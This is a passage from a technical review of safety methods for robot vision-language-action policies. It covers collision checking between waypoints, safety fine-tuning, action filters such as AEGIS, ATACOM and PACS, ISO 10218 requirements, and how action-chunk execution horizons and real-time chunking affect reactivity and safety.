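Liu, Zhang and You call their method "path-safe", where "path" means the sample's progression from noise to finished plan, not the robot's movement between waypoints. For the robot's own path, AegisFlow adds up barrier values at the waypoints, and the other methods in this section also check only waypoints or predicted positions.

How much this matters depends on the spacing. If two waypoints both touch a round obstacle of radius $r$ and lie a distance $d$ apart, the straight line between them cuts into the obstacle by

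$$r - \sqrt{r^2 - d^2/4}$$

If a gripper moves at 50 cm per second around a pillar with a radius of 5 cm, 50 commands per second put the waypoints 1 cm apart, and the straight line between them cuts a quarter of a millimetre into the pillar. Yao and colleagues recorded their demonstrations at two commands per second. At that rate, a gripper moving at only 20 cm per second would cover 10 cm between waypoints, and the line could pass through the middle of the pillar even though both waypoints are permitted.

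Yao and colleagues' height limit avoids this problem because the space above a table is convex. Around obstacles, the software can widen the safety margin by the furthest a straight line between waypoints could cut into it, as long as something limits the distance between waypoints. Without such a limit, no fixed margin is enough, and a trapped path is the extreme case. The calculation is harder for joint commands because a straight line in joint angles is usually a curve in space.

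### Training the limits into the policy

All these corrections require someone to measure the obstacles and run a solver while the robot works. PACT moves that effort into training. It starts with a finished policy, lets it act in simulated scenes, and uses guidance to calculate how each action should have been safer. The network then learns to make the guided prediction by itself:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(a^t,t,o) - \tilde\epsilon(a^t,t,o) \big\rVert^2$$

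The cost function needs exact object positions, but only during training. Afterwards the policy runs from its normal observations at its normal speed.

Wu and colleagues increase the guidance strength gradually because a sudden increase makes the policy lose its ability to do its task. The policy then reaches unfamiliar situations, and its training doesn't prepare it to recover from them because PACT uses neither demonstrations nor rewards. Setting the final strength too high has the same effect.

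Four policies were trained with penalties for a badly aimed gripper, poor alignment between the two hands, and wrong rotation. A run then counted as safe if the robot didn't poke, drop or topple anything. The table gives averages over seven simulated two-handed tasks.

| Policy | Success before | Success after | Safe before | Safe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45% | 73% | 41% | 65% |
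| 3D Diffusion Policy | 27% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| RDT-1B | 56% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
| π0.5 | 56% | 81% | 37% | 62% |

Safety and success rose together, probably because careful handling lowers the costs. A bottle held squarely above the cup is safer and more likely to fill it. A rule that conflicts with the task, such as a fence across the shortest route, might not give the same result. On a real robot, across four tasks that included transferring an egg and assembling a graphics card, the share of safe runs rose by 36 percentage points and average task progress by 37.

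After training, π0.5 still poked, dropped or toppled something in 38% of runs. Wu and colleagues advise treating the method as a way to reduce risk, not as a formal guarantee. Training also can't account for a rule added afterward, whereas DiRecT and SafeFlow can account for a new obstacle in the next plan.

The two approaches could work well together. A policy that rarely generates forbidden movements needs fewer and smaller corrections, so its samples stay closer to what it learned. Giaretta and colleagues suggest combining their method with fine-tuning to reduce computing time while the robot is running.

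## Can commands be corrected after any policy has produced them?

A safety filter sits between the policy and the robot's controller. It checks each finished command against the rule and changes any that would break it. The filter doesn't need token scores, noise or a velocity field, so the same one can work with a policy that outputs bins, one with a flow-matching head, or a model that someone else hosts. The type of action head therefore has little effect on whether software can enforce a limit.

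The representation still matters in two ways. First, the two main filters described below take velocities as input, gripper velocities in one case and joint velocities in the other, so if a policy outputs absolute joint targets, its commands must be converted. Second, a finished command contains no information about the alternatives the policy might have chosen, which affects what the robot does after a correction.

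### One forbidden action, several corrections

Suppose a glass stands 3 cm to the right of a gripper, and the policy chooses among four actions. The policy gives a probability of 0.5 to moving 4 cm right, which is forbidden because it would hit the glass. The other three actions are permitted. The table shows how often the robot would take each action under different corrections.

| Correction | 4 cm right | 2 cm left | 2 cm up | 2 cm right | Stop |
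|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Replacement with a stop | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Replacement at random (rounded) | 0 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0 |

Masking keeps the policy's relative preferences among the permitted actions. Replacement swaps the forbidden action either for a stop, so the robot stands still half the time, or for a permitted action picked at random. Projection swaps the forbidden action for the nearest permitted one, a move 2 cm to the right. This makes the policy's least likely choice its most likely one and leaves the gripper 1 cm from the glass.

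Some policies always take the most likely action. With masking, such a policy would move left every time. With a stop as the replacement, it would never move, and with projection it would always move towards the glass.

A filter that runs after the policy can't mask forbidden actions because it doesn't have the policy's probabilities. It could resample until a command passes if the policy samples its actions, as a diffusion head does, but a regression head, or a token policy that always takes the top token, would return the same forbidden action every time.

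The simplest way to correct a continuous command is clipping, which cuts each number back to its own limit. Clipping and projection give the same result if the permitted set is a box, but they can differ under the earlier speed limit of 25 mm per step. For the step over a cup, (20, 10, 30), clipping each axis to ±14.4 mm gives (14.4, 10, 14.4), so the gripper rises at 39 degrees instead of 53 and may hit the cup. Projection shortens the step without changing its direction. The token-by-token mask couldn't do this, so a filter that acts on the complete command can do better than a mask inside the policy.

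### What reinforcement learning tried first

These corrections come from reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error and a filter has to prevent damage during the trials. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts 47 earlier works into replacement, projection and masking. All three rely on a check that verifies each action before accepting it. As in Yüksel and Aksaray's method, every state that the action could lead to must also offer a verified action. If the model behind the check covers everything the real system can do, the check never accepts an unsafe action, though it may reject some safe ones.

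Krasowski and colleagues tested the approaches on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each. Filtered policies never broke the rules, while unfiltered ones still broke them after training converged. Replacement was the easiest to build, yet it earned the highest average reward. Projection caused more trouble because rounding errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, so the software needed a backup controller. Projected actions also land on the edge of the permitted set, which often left few permitted actions for the next step.

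This ranking may not hold for robot arms with pretrained policies. The benchmark's policies trained with the filter in place, so they could adapt to it, and they did even better when penalized for each intervention. A VLA usually gets its filter only after training. Also, random replacement worked well for a hovering quadrotor but seems unsuitable for an arm pouring coffee.

At the time, masking existed only for discrete actions, apart from a simple rescaling that Krasowski and colleagues proposed themselves. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended it to any convex permitted set. Their ray mask shrinks the whole action space until it fits inside the permitted set:

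$$a^r = c + \frac{\lambda_{r}(a)}{\lambda(a)}\,(a - c)$$

Here $c$ is the centre of the permitted set, $\lambda_r$ is the distance from $c$ to the edge of the permitted set in the direction of the action $a$, and $\lambda$ is the distance from $c$ to the edge of the full action space in the same direction. If commands range from −50 to 50 mm and the permitted range is −25 to 25 mm, the ray mask halves every command.

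The generator mask describes the permitted set as $c + G\beta$, where each number in $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1. The policy outputs $\beta$, so every action it can produce is permitted. The distributional mask applies token masking to a continuous probability density. The masked density has no closed form, so sampling from it requires a random walk. On a task with six action dimensions, training with the distributional mask took about 170 times as long as training without a mask, compared with 1.6 times for the generator mask and 2.7 times for the ray mask.

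In a task where a point had to reach a goal behind an obstacle, the average score was −60 with random replacement, −20 with the ray mask, −14 with the distributional mask and +19 with the generator mask. For a simulated walker with a limit on its combined motor power, the ray mask scored 1,942, the generator mask 1,444 and replacement 235, although scores varied widely between runs. On two quadrotor tasks, the masks and replacement scored about the same. So the advantage replacement showed earlier seems to have depended on the task and on how crude the first continuous mask was.

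The ray mask also changes permitted commands, which is a serious drawback for a policy that has finished training. In the example above, a 20 mm step obeys the limit but comes out as 10 mm. A policy trained with the mask would have learned to output 40 mm when it needs 20 mm, but a pretrained VLA has not learned this, so its movements would fall short even when nothing is in the way. Projection leaves permitted commands unchanged, which is probably one reason filters for VLAs tend to use it.

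### AEGIS: a small optimisation for every command

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, applied projection to VLAs. Their filter, AEGIS, is the one that English and colleagues later used as a baseline for their whole-chunk correction. For each command $u_{vla}$, it finds the closest command that satisfies a CBF condition:

$$\min_u\ \lVert u - u_{vla}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x) \ge -10\,h(x)$$

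The function $h$ measures the gap between two ellipsoids, one around the gripper and one around an obstacle. In the simulation, a command $u$ moves the gripper at $0.2u$ metres per second. If commands range from −1 to 1, as is usual in this simulator, the gripper moves along one axis at up to 20 cm per second. In a head-on approach, the condition allows that speed until the gap is about 2 cm, so the filter leaves the command unchanged until then.

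Finding the obstacle is much more complicated. A vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, uses the scene and the instruction to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. An object detector, GroundingDINO, locates that object in the image, and the software uses depth data from two viewpoints to convert it into a cloud of points in space. To remove noise, the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre. It then keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it.

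Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if perception is accurate and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. Their noise removal can break the second condition. On an upright 30 cm stick with evenly spread points, discarding the 20% of points farthest from the center cuts 3 cm off each end, so the ellipsoid may leave the top of the stick unprotected.

The AEGIS results in the previous section came from a version of the SafeLIBERO tests in which the gripper could move but not rotate. When the gripper could also rotate, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9% and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. On the long tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, while the share of collision-free episodes rose from 16.5% to 59.8%.

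Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to errors in identifying, locating and measuring obstacles, and to parts of the arm outside the gripper's ellipsoid. They report a computing time of 0.356 milliseconds per command, which must refer to the optimisation alone, since a large vision-language model can't run that quickly. They also tried AEGIS on a real Franka arm, but showed the results in a video and didn't report success rates.

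AEGIS doesn't protect the rest of the arm, and Hu and colleagues left fast-moving obstacles to future work. Newer filters that address these gaps include *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) and *VLPSA* (2026), which is designed for full-body safety.

### Safe, but stuck or lost

A filter that works correctly can still stop a robot from finishing its task. In the example with the glass, projection stops the gripper 1 cm short. The policy keeps producing commands to move right, the filter keeps correcting them, and the gripper stays where it is. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes how repeated projection keeps the robot safe near the obstacle but provides no route around it. The paper proposes keeping the barrier as a hard constraint and adding a soft preference for safe commands that lead around the obstacle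 and back to the task. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) corrects the whole chunk together, as English and colleagues did, and a real arm with this filter went around a bottle and finished its task.

The robot may also get past the obstacle and then fail. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS push the gripper higher than it had usually been in the training data. At that height, the policy behaved erratically and sometimes never resumed the task. Braking along the planned path would avoid these unfamiliar positions, but it can't get the robot past something that blocks the path.

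Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, changed the demonstrations instead of the filter. They kept the total number of demonstrations fixed but replaced some of the usual ones with recordings of the same task along curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right. A robot that the filter pushes off its usual path is then more likely to end up somewhere the demonstrations covered. In a second version, the demonstrators steered around actual obstacles, which is more direct but requires knowing the hazards in advance. On a real Franka arm with obstacles blocking the normal path, up to 90% of runs were both safe and successful, compared with 0% for nominal policies.

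Huang and colleagues also prove that mixing in varied demonstrations brings the training data closer to the states the robot visits under the filter, provided that the states those demonstrations cover are already closer to them than the states in the usual demonstrations are. The two-line proof does not show whether curved paths meet this condition. The evidence that they do comes from the robot experiments.

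A filter can therefore enforce a limit on any policy, but the policy may need new training data to finish its tasks under that filter.

### ATACOM: an action space without forbidden actions

ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) reinterprets the policy's output so that every value leads to a permitted command. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, give the theory. A gripper at position $p$ with a fence at 0.6 metres is the simplest case. The rule is $p - 0.6 \le 0$. ATACOM adds a variable $\mu$ for the remaining distance, which turns the inequality into an equation:

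$$p - 0.6 + \mu = 0, \qquad \mu \ge 0$$

The pairs $(p, \mu)$ that satisfy the equation lie on a line. With more joints and more rules, the pairs form a curved surface, the constraint manifold. The gripper stays behind the fence as long as the pair moves along this surface and $\mu$ doesn't become negative.

ATACOM ensures the second condition by letting $\mu$ change only at a rate proportional to a function $\alpha(\mu)$ that is zero when $\mu$ is zero. The remaining distance can then shrink ever more slowly but never reach zero. The directions along the surface form its tangent space, and the policy's output $u$ selects a movement within it. If the robot controls the gripper's speed directly and $\alpha(\mu) = 10\mu$ (chosen for illustration), the result is

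$$\dot p = \frac{10\mu}{\sqrt{1+(10\mu)^2}}\;u$$

At 60 cm from the fence, the gripper moves at 99% of the speed the policy commands. At 5 cm it moves at 45%, and at 1 cm at 10%. If the software updates often enough, no bounded output can push the gripper through the fence. The factor is the same in both directions, so in this simple case the gripper also backs away slowly. A CBF filter would let it back away at full speed.

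The general controller has three terms:

$$\begin{bmatrix} u_s \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J_u^{\dagger}\psi \;-\; \lambda J_u^{\dagger} c \;+\; B_u u$$

On the left, $u_s$ goes to the robot and $u_\mu$ drives the extra variables. The matrix $J_u$ describes how the inputs change the constraints, and $J_u^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse. The first term cancels any drift $\psi$ that the robot's own dynamics cause. The second term pulls the robot back if a disturbance has caused a violation $c$. In the third term, $B_u$ converts the policy's output into movement along the surface.

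The proof requires an accurate dynamics model and smooth constraint functions. The robot must also never reach more limits at once than it has inputs, which means at most seven for an arm with seven joints. The motors must be strong enough to carry out the corrected command, which the geometry doesn't ensure. If disturbances are bounded, violations can still occur, but the theory limits their size.

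*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) uses ATACOM to correct the commands of two pretrained policies. In one test, a real Franka arm used π0 to put fruit and balls into a box. The team had fine-tuned π0 on about 300 demonstrations without ATACOM. The policy issued joint velocities 15 times a second, and ATACOM recalculated the correction 60 times a second as the arm moved. Spheres covered critical areas along the arm, so the rules applied to more than the gripper.

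Every run with ATACOM was safe, whereas π0 alone often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. The average success rate stayed about the same. It fell on the hardest task but rose on the easiest, where keeping clear of the table gave the gripper a better grasp. Successful runs took an average of 25 seconds instead of 23. Picking up a ball next to a large box slowed the most, from 23 seconds to 30.

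The other test used Octo to play air hockey with a simulated Kuka arm, with 500 episodes at each of several stages of fine-tuning. Without ATACOM, Octo broke the limits heavily even though all its demonstrations were safe, so imitating safe behaviour was not enough to make the policy safe. With ATACOM, it never broke the limits and scored about as often.

These experiments test the control method more than the perception it relies on. On the Franka arm, Tölle and colleagues used several depth cameras and drew the boxes around obstacles by hand so that the boxes would be reliable. AEGIS had to detect obstacles itself, so the difference between its 69% and ATACOM's perfect record doesn't show that ATACOM is the better algorithm.

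### Limits on the motion itself

AEGIS and ATACOM correct commands, but a limit in the robot's controller can act on the motion. The PD controller from earlier pressed on a tabletop with a torque of 10 newton-metres because its target lay inside the table. If the motor drive caps the torque at 4 newton-metres, the joint pushes with at most 4, whatever target the policy outputs and however it produced it. A monitor that measures the joints' actual speed can also detect when an arm exceeds the speed limit while catching up with an earlier command, a violation that a mask on commands would miss.

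These limits, however, use little or no information about the scene. The same torque cap applies whether the arm is pressing on a table or a hand, and it has to be high enough for the arm to lift its load. A speed monitor doesn't prevent the gripper from knocking over a glass at low speed.

For industrial robots, the standard ISO 10218 specifies such limits, and the ISO published a new edition in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by ISO committee member Matthias Umbreit, lists some of its safety functions:

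| Safety function | Required result | Default reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions cease | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that the protective device controls cease | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Speed stays at or below a set limit of no more than 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

All three are mandatory. PL (performance level) and SIL (safety integrity level) both rate the reliability of a safety function. PL d means a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A designer can depart from the defaults after a more comprehensive risk assessment. The emergency stop has the lowest requirement, probably because it is a backup that depends on someone pressing a button in time. The 2025 edition also calls for a "normal stop" that doesn't accidentally release the load, since stopping can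 cause harm too.

According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the first part of the standard now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition. It also splits robots into two classes and allows less reliable controls for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard.

If people share the robot's workspace, speed and separation monitoring can keep the robot far enough away to stop before it reaches them. In simplified form, the required distance is

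$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2b}$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ is the robot's speed, $t_r$ is the system's reaction time, $b$ is the braking deceleration and $t_b = v_r/b$ is the braking time. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At a speed of 1 metre per second, the robot needs a distance of 68 cm. At 250 mm per second, it needs 27 cm. Sensor errors and the reach of an outstretched arm require additional margins. None of these quantities depends on the action representation.

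The alternative is power and force limiting, which allows contact but restricts how hard the robot may press. IBF Solutions explains that the standard distinguishes clamping a body part, such as a hand against a table, from pushing one that can move away. The standard limits force for broad contact and pressure for contact with sharp edges.

### Why certification doesn't rest on the policy

A speed monitor has a defined input, a threshold and a reaction. Engineers can estimate how often it will fail from the failure rates and redundancy of its parts. No comparable calculation exists for a neural network with billions of parameters. Testing alone is impractical, because showing with 95% confidence that a policy causes less than one dangerous failure per million hours would take about 3 million hours of operation without such a failure, or roughly 340 years on one robot. Fine-tuning the policy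 would change its behaviour and weaken that evidence, but would not affect the speed monitor.

A filter such as AEGIS doesn't solve this problem because, although its optimisation is simple, its inputs come from learned perception. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a provably safe system also needs perception whose errors are verified to stay within known bounds. At AEGIS's collision rate on SafeLIBERO, the robot would hit something more than once a minute. Those scenes were designed to cause collisions, and most of the collisions would hurt nobody, but the rate is still far above what PL d allows. It is more realistic to use such a filter to protect glasses and bottles, and certified functions underneath it to protect people.

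European law gives manufacturers a reason to follow the standard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of the 2025 edition to the list of harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A robot that conforms to them is now presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive. On 20 January 2027, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive and the Commission's list expires, so the standards would presumably need a listing under the new regulation to keep this legal effect.

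The standard doesn't cover many of the robots that VLA developers have in mind. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes consumer products, medical robots and service robots in places open to the public. The second part covers a specific application, including the tools and workpieces, so general-purpose policies fit it awkwardly. A force limit that is safe for a padded gripper may not be safe once the robot has picked up a knife, and a torque cap can't detect the knife.

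## What changes when the policy commits to several actions at once?

Most of the filters in the previous section check one command just before the robot executes it. With a chunk, software can check the whole planned movement before the robot starts. However, the later commands in a chunk are based on an observation that is old by the time the robot executes them. The observation's age depends mainly on the execution horizon $s$, the number of commands the robot executes before it switches to a new chunk. The prediction horizon $H$, the number of commands in the chunk, only sets an upper limit.

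### A fence and a passer-by

Suppose a gripper moves straight towards a fence 75 mm away. The policy outputs a chunk of ten 10 mm steps at ten commands a second, and a rule allows at most 10 mm per step. Every step passes this rule, but the first seven move the gripper 70 mm and the eighth takes it across the fence. A checker that adds up the steps detects the crossing before the gripper moves. The software can then cut the chunk after step seven, shrink every step to 7 mm or run the policy again to get a different chunk. A position rule applied to one command at a time would also reject step eight, but only when the gripper is 5 mm from the fence.

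People are harder to plan around than the fence because they move. The chunk lasts one second, long enough for someone to walk 1.6 metres. A person who was outside the camera's view when the policy computed the chunk could be standing next to the gripper by step ten. The check against the fence would still be valid then.

Real systems have similar delays. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes running π0.5 at 50 commands a second, with each chunk taking about six control steps to compute. If the robot executes 25 commands per chunk, the last of them is based on images that are 0.6 seconds old, and the same person covers almost a metre in that time.

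Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM-Chunk*, give a measure of how stale a command is. They compare the executed command $a$ with the command $\hat a$ that the policy would choose first if it could start again from the current observation $o$:

$$\text{Align}(a, o) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o)}\big[\exp(-\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2)\big]$$

The score is 1 if the two always agree and approaches 0 as they diverge. Computing it exactly would require running the policy at every step, which chunking is supposed to avoid. DREAM-Chunk instead samples several chunks from one observation and uses a small network to predict what the robot would observe under each. At every step, the software takes the next command from the chunk whose prediction best matches the latest observation. On a precise insertion task with outside disturbances, this raised π0.5's success rate from 10% to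 65%.

Switching chunks also makes the safety check harder. One chunk may take the robot to the left of a vase and another to the right, and the check may permit both, but switching halfway could send the robot straight into the vase. The software would have to check the combined path at every switch.

### Why not replan after every command?

The robot could respond to new observations sooner if the policy computed a new chunk after every command, but large policies are too slow for this on a real robot. Even in simulation, where the simulator can wait for the policy, very short execution horizons often perform badly.

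*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the demonstrations. A person who pauses before inserting a table leg knows how long the pause has lasted, but a policy that receives only the last two camera frames has no record of this. If it replans at every step, it may hover over the hole until time runs out. Executing a long chunk of actions helps because the chunk includes the end of the pause.

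In an experiment on simulated furniture assembly, policies predicted 15 commands at a time and executed between 1 and 15 of them (the horizon) before predicting again. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best with an intermediate horizon. Those trained on a scripted demonstrator that used only information the policy also had did best with a horizon of one. When the script also included repeated alignment movements and pauses whose length the policy could not observe, longer horizons regained their advantage.

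If missing history is the cause, more camera frames should help. The table shows success rates on two real tasks, each with 20 trials per setting. In one, a robot tips a single pill out of a bottle, and in the other it slides a slip of paper into a tight bag.

| Frames | Pill, $s=2$ | Pill, $s=4$ | Pill, $s=8$ | Paper, $s=2$ | Paper, $s=4$ | Paper, $s=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
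| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

The best horizon changed from the longest with two frames of history to the shortest with eight or more. The best eight-frame policy beat the best two-frame policy by 15 points on one task and 5 on the other, which could be chance with 20 trials. The shift in the best horizon is more convincing because it also appeared in four simulated tasks. Longer histories need more data, which probably explains the drop at 12 frames. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that imitated the ideal script did best with a horizon of four, because small errors took it into situations it hadn't learned to handle.

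Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, studied π0.5 with moving objects, including cubes on a conveyor belt. In two simulated benchmarks, the best prediction horizon was about one second. On the conveyor, the best execution horizon $s$ depended on how long they had fine-tuned the model. After 1,000 training steps, the policy did best with $s=5$ (71% success), and after 5,000 steps with $s=15$ (67%). The policy trained for 5,000 steps barely moved at the start of each chunk, so frequent replanning made it keep repeating that slow start.

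The timing of computation also mattered. With $s=10$, policies that made the robot wait for each new chunk succeeded in 20% of trials, while those that computed the next chunk during the movement succeeded in 60% to 75%. These comparisons had only 15 to 20 trials per setting.

Li and colleagues also found that executing commands at 30 per second instead of 20 raised one method's success on the fast belt from 13% to 93%. The arm moves 1.5 times as fast, so it finishes the same chunk sooner and the cube has less time to move away. But a limit of 10 mm per step then allows 300 mm per second instead of 200, so anyone who changes the command rate has to recalculate the limit.

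### Committing for longer in open space

No fixed horizon suits a whole task. *When to Switch* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that errors within a chunk concentrate where the robot changes from one part of a task to the next, such as from approaching to grasping, and that these errors grow sharply as chunks get longer. Other researchers therefore let the horizon vary. In a bowl-stacking run, *PACE* (2026) executed 27 to 31 commands at a time while the arm approached and carried the bowl, but only 7 when lining it up. The learned selector in *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) often chose a horizon near one during insertion.

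*ChunkTrust* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the horizon based on how much the chunk's high-frequency content changes while the flow-matching head generates it, and how smoothly the new movement continues the previous one. This raised π0.5's success rate by 6.8 percentage points across 50 simulated tasks. On four real household tasks, the average progress score rose from 50.4% to 57.5%. Li and colleagues tried a selector that replans when the policy's candidate chunks disagree, but it never beat the best fixed horizon. The candidates can agree even when the object is about to move away.

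These methods are designed for task success, not safety. They commit for longest when the arm is moving through open space, where a person is also likely to walk into its path. ChunkTrust doesn't check new observations while the robot executes the chosen commands. A robot with such a selector still needs a faster system to detect people.

### PACS: slowing down on the planned path

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) introduces path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), which combines the chunk's planned path with fresh measurements of people and other moving objects. PACS changes the robot's speed along the path but not the path itself, so it avoids AEGIS's problem of pushing the gripper to heights the policy hadn't learned to handle.

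For each chunk, the software adds the predicted joint changes to the current joint angles to get a list of waypoints. It then computes the fastest trajectory through those waypoints that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. While the robot moves, the software repeats a safety check up to 1,000 times a second. Each time, it takes the next short piece of the trajectory, adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path, and checks whether the combination is safe. If it is, the robot continues; otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last successful check. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore always has a verified way to stop.

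The software can't know where a hand will go, so it calculates everywhere the hand could be. This is the reachable set:

$$\mathcal R(t) = \{\chi(t; x_0, u(\cdot)) \;:\; x_0 \in \mathcal X_0,\ u(t') \in \mathcal U \text{ for all } t'\}$$

Here $\chi$ is the hand's state at time $t$ if it starts at $x_0$ and moves according to $u$. The set $\mathcal X_0$ contains every starting state consistent with the measurement, and $\mathcal U$ contains every movement within the assumed limits on speed and acceleration. The software does the same for the arm, allowing for tracking errors, and checks whether the two could overlap.

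If the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop and a person's hand can move at 1.6 metres per second, the hand's reachable set extends 32 cm in every direction, plus a margin for measurement errors and sensor delay. The hand could travel 1.6 metres during a one-second chunk, but the software only has to predict the hand's position until the arm could be at rest, because the next check uses a new measurement.

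Speed and separation monitoring requires the arm to be at rest by the time the two sets could overlap, while power and force limiting only caps its kinetic energy. Römer and colleagues set the limit at 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot could clamp, and 0.001 joules for contact near the eye. If the moving part of the arm had an effective mass of 3 kg (chosen for illustration), these limits would allow speeds of about 42, 10 and 2.6 cm per second.

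The policy also has to tolerate the interruptions. Römer and colleagues gave their policy camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so that slowing the robot wouldn't produce unusual inputs.

The first tests of PACS used three simulated tasks with a ball moving across a tabletop. The results table gives task success over 100 runs per task.

| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
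| Cartesian controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS trajectory, braking off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| CBF filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, one command at a time, no contact | 97% | 26% | 0% | 41% |
| PACS, whole path, no contact | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, whole path, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

Römer and colleagues report a gain of up to 68% over reactive filters, which is the difference in percentage points between success rates of 72% and 4%. But the 72% was measured with gentle contact allowed, while the CBF filter had to avoid all contact. When both follow the same rule, the gap is 65 points. Braking itself hardly reduced success, which was 70% with braking turned off. The larger loss, from 91% to 70%, came mostly from converting gripper commands into joint commands.

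On a real Franka arm, a diffusion policy sorted blocks next to a person, took blocks from a hand and moved a fork into a mouth. The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a cut-out mouth, not a person. SmolVLA also did the handover task. Average success was 80% with PACS and 79% without, over 30 runs per task and policy. Every run without PACS broke the safety rule, with the robot in violation 56% of the time, while no run with PACS broke it. On the sorting task, PACS succeeded in 80% of runs and a CBF filter in 43%. This 37-point gap is probably a better guide to the practical benefit than the gap in simulation, where the CBF filter hardly worked at all.

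The guarantee requires known bounds on measurement errors, on how fast people and objects can move, and on how far the arm strays from its planned trajectory. It doesn't cover a person the sensors miss. The policies in these tests executed only about 0.2 seconds of each chunk before replanning, so the tests provide little evidence about keeping to a path for a full second.

Braking can't get the robot past a fixed obstacle, and Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work. *VLPSA* also treats the chunk as a desired trajectory, but its filter can leave the path where safety requires it. Corrections during sampling can change the path too. A robot could use one of these two methods for furniture and PACS for people, who usually move out of the way.

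### Real-time chunking: fixing part of the output

A robot that computes its next chunk of actions while moving has to join it to the current one. If the old chunk goes over an obstacle and the new one goes under it, an abrupt switch would jerk the arm, and averaging the two could steer it into the obstacle. When Black and colleagues tried averaging on real robots with 100 and 200 milliseconds of added delay, the arms oscillated so strongly that they triggered the robots' protective stop.

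An alternative, real-time chunking, treats generating a new chunk like filling in the missing part of a picture. If computing a chunk takes $d$ control steps, the robot will execute the next $d$ commands of the old chunk before the new one is ready. The software holds these commands fixed, and the flow-matching head generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them.

It does so by adding a correction to the velocity field at each sampling step:

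$$v' = v_\theta + \min\!\Big(\beta,\ \frac{1-\tau}{\tau\, r_\tau^2}\Big)\,\big(Y-\hat A^1\big)^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(W)\,\frac{\partial \hat A^1}{\partial A^\tau}, \qquad r_\tau^2 = \frac{(1-\tau)^2}{\tau^2+(1-\tau)^2}$$

Here $Y$ contains the remaining commands of the old chunk, and $\hat A^1 = A^\tau + (1-\tau)v_\theta$ is the finished chunk predicted from the current sample. Their difference measures how far the new chunk departs from the old one. The derivative converts that difference into a change to the current sample, and $\beta$ caps the correction, which is otherwise unstable with few sampling steps.

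The weights $W$ determine how strongly each command has to match its counterpart in the old chunk. With $H=50$, $s=25$ and $d=6$, the first six commands have a weight of 1. The weight then falls from 0.88 for the seventh command to 0.19 for the sixteenth, and it is zero for the last 25, which have no counterpart. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) calls these three parts the committed prefix, the soft-conditioning window and the free tail.

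Black and colleagues tested the method with π0.5 on six tasks for a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. Adding up to 200 milliseconds of delay didn't reduce how much work the robot did per unit of time, but the added delay did reduce it when the robot paused between chunks.

The new chunk matches the fixed commands only approximately. The robot executes those commands from the old chunk, so the mismatch does no direct harm, but it can cause a jump when the robot switches to the new chunk. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) instead supplies the fixed commands to the network during training, which works better for delays of two steps or more.

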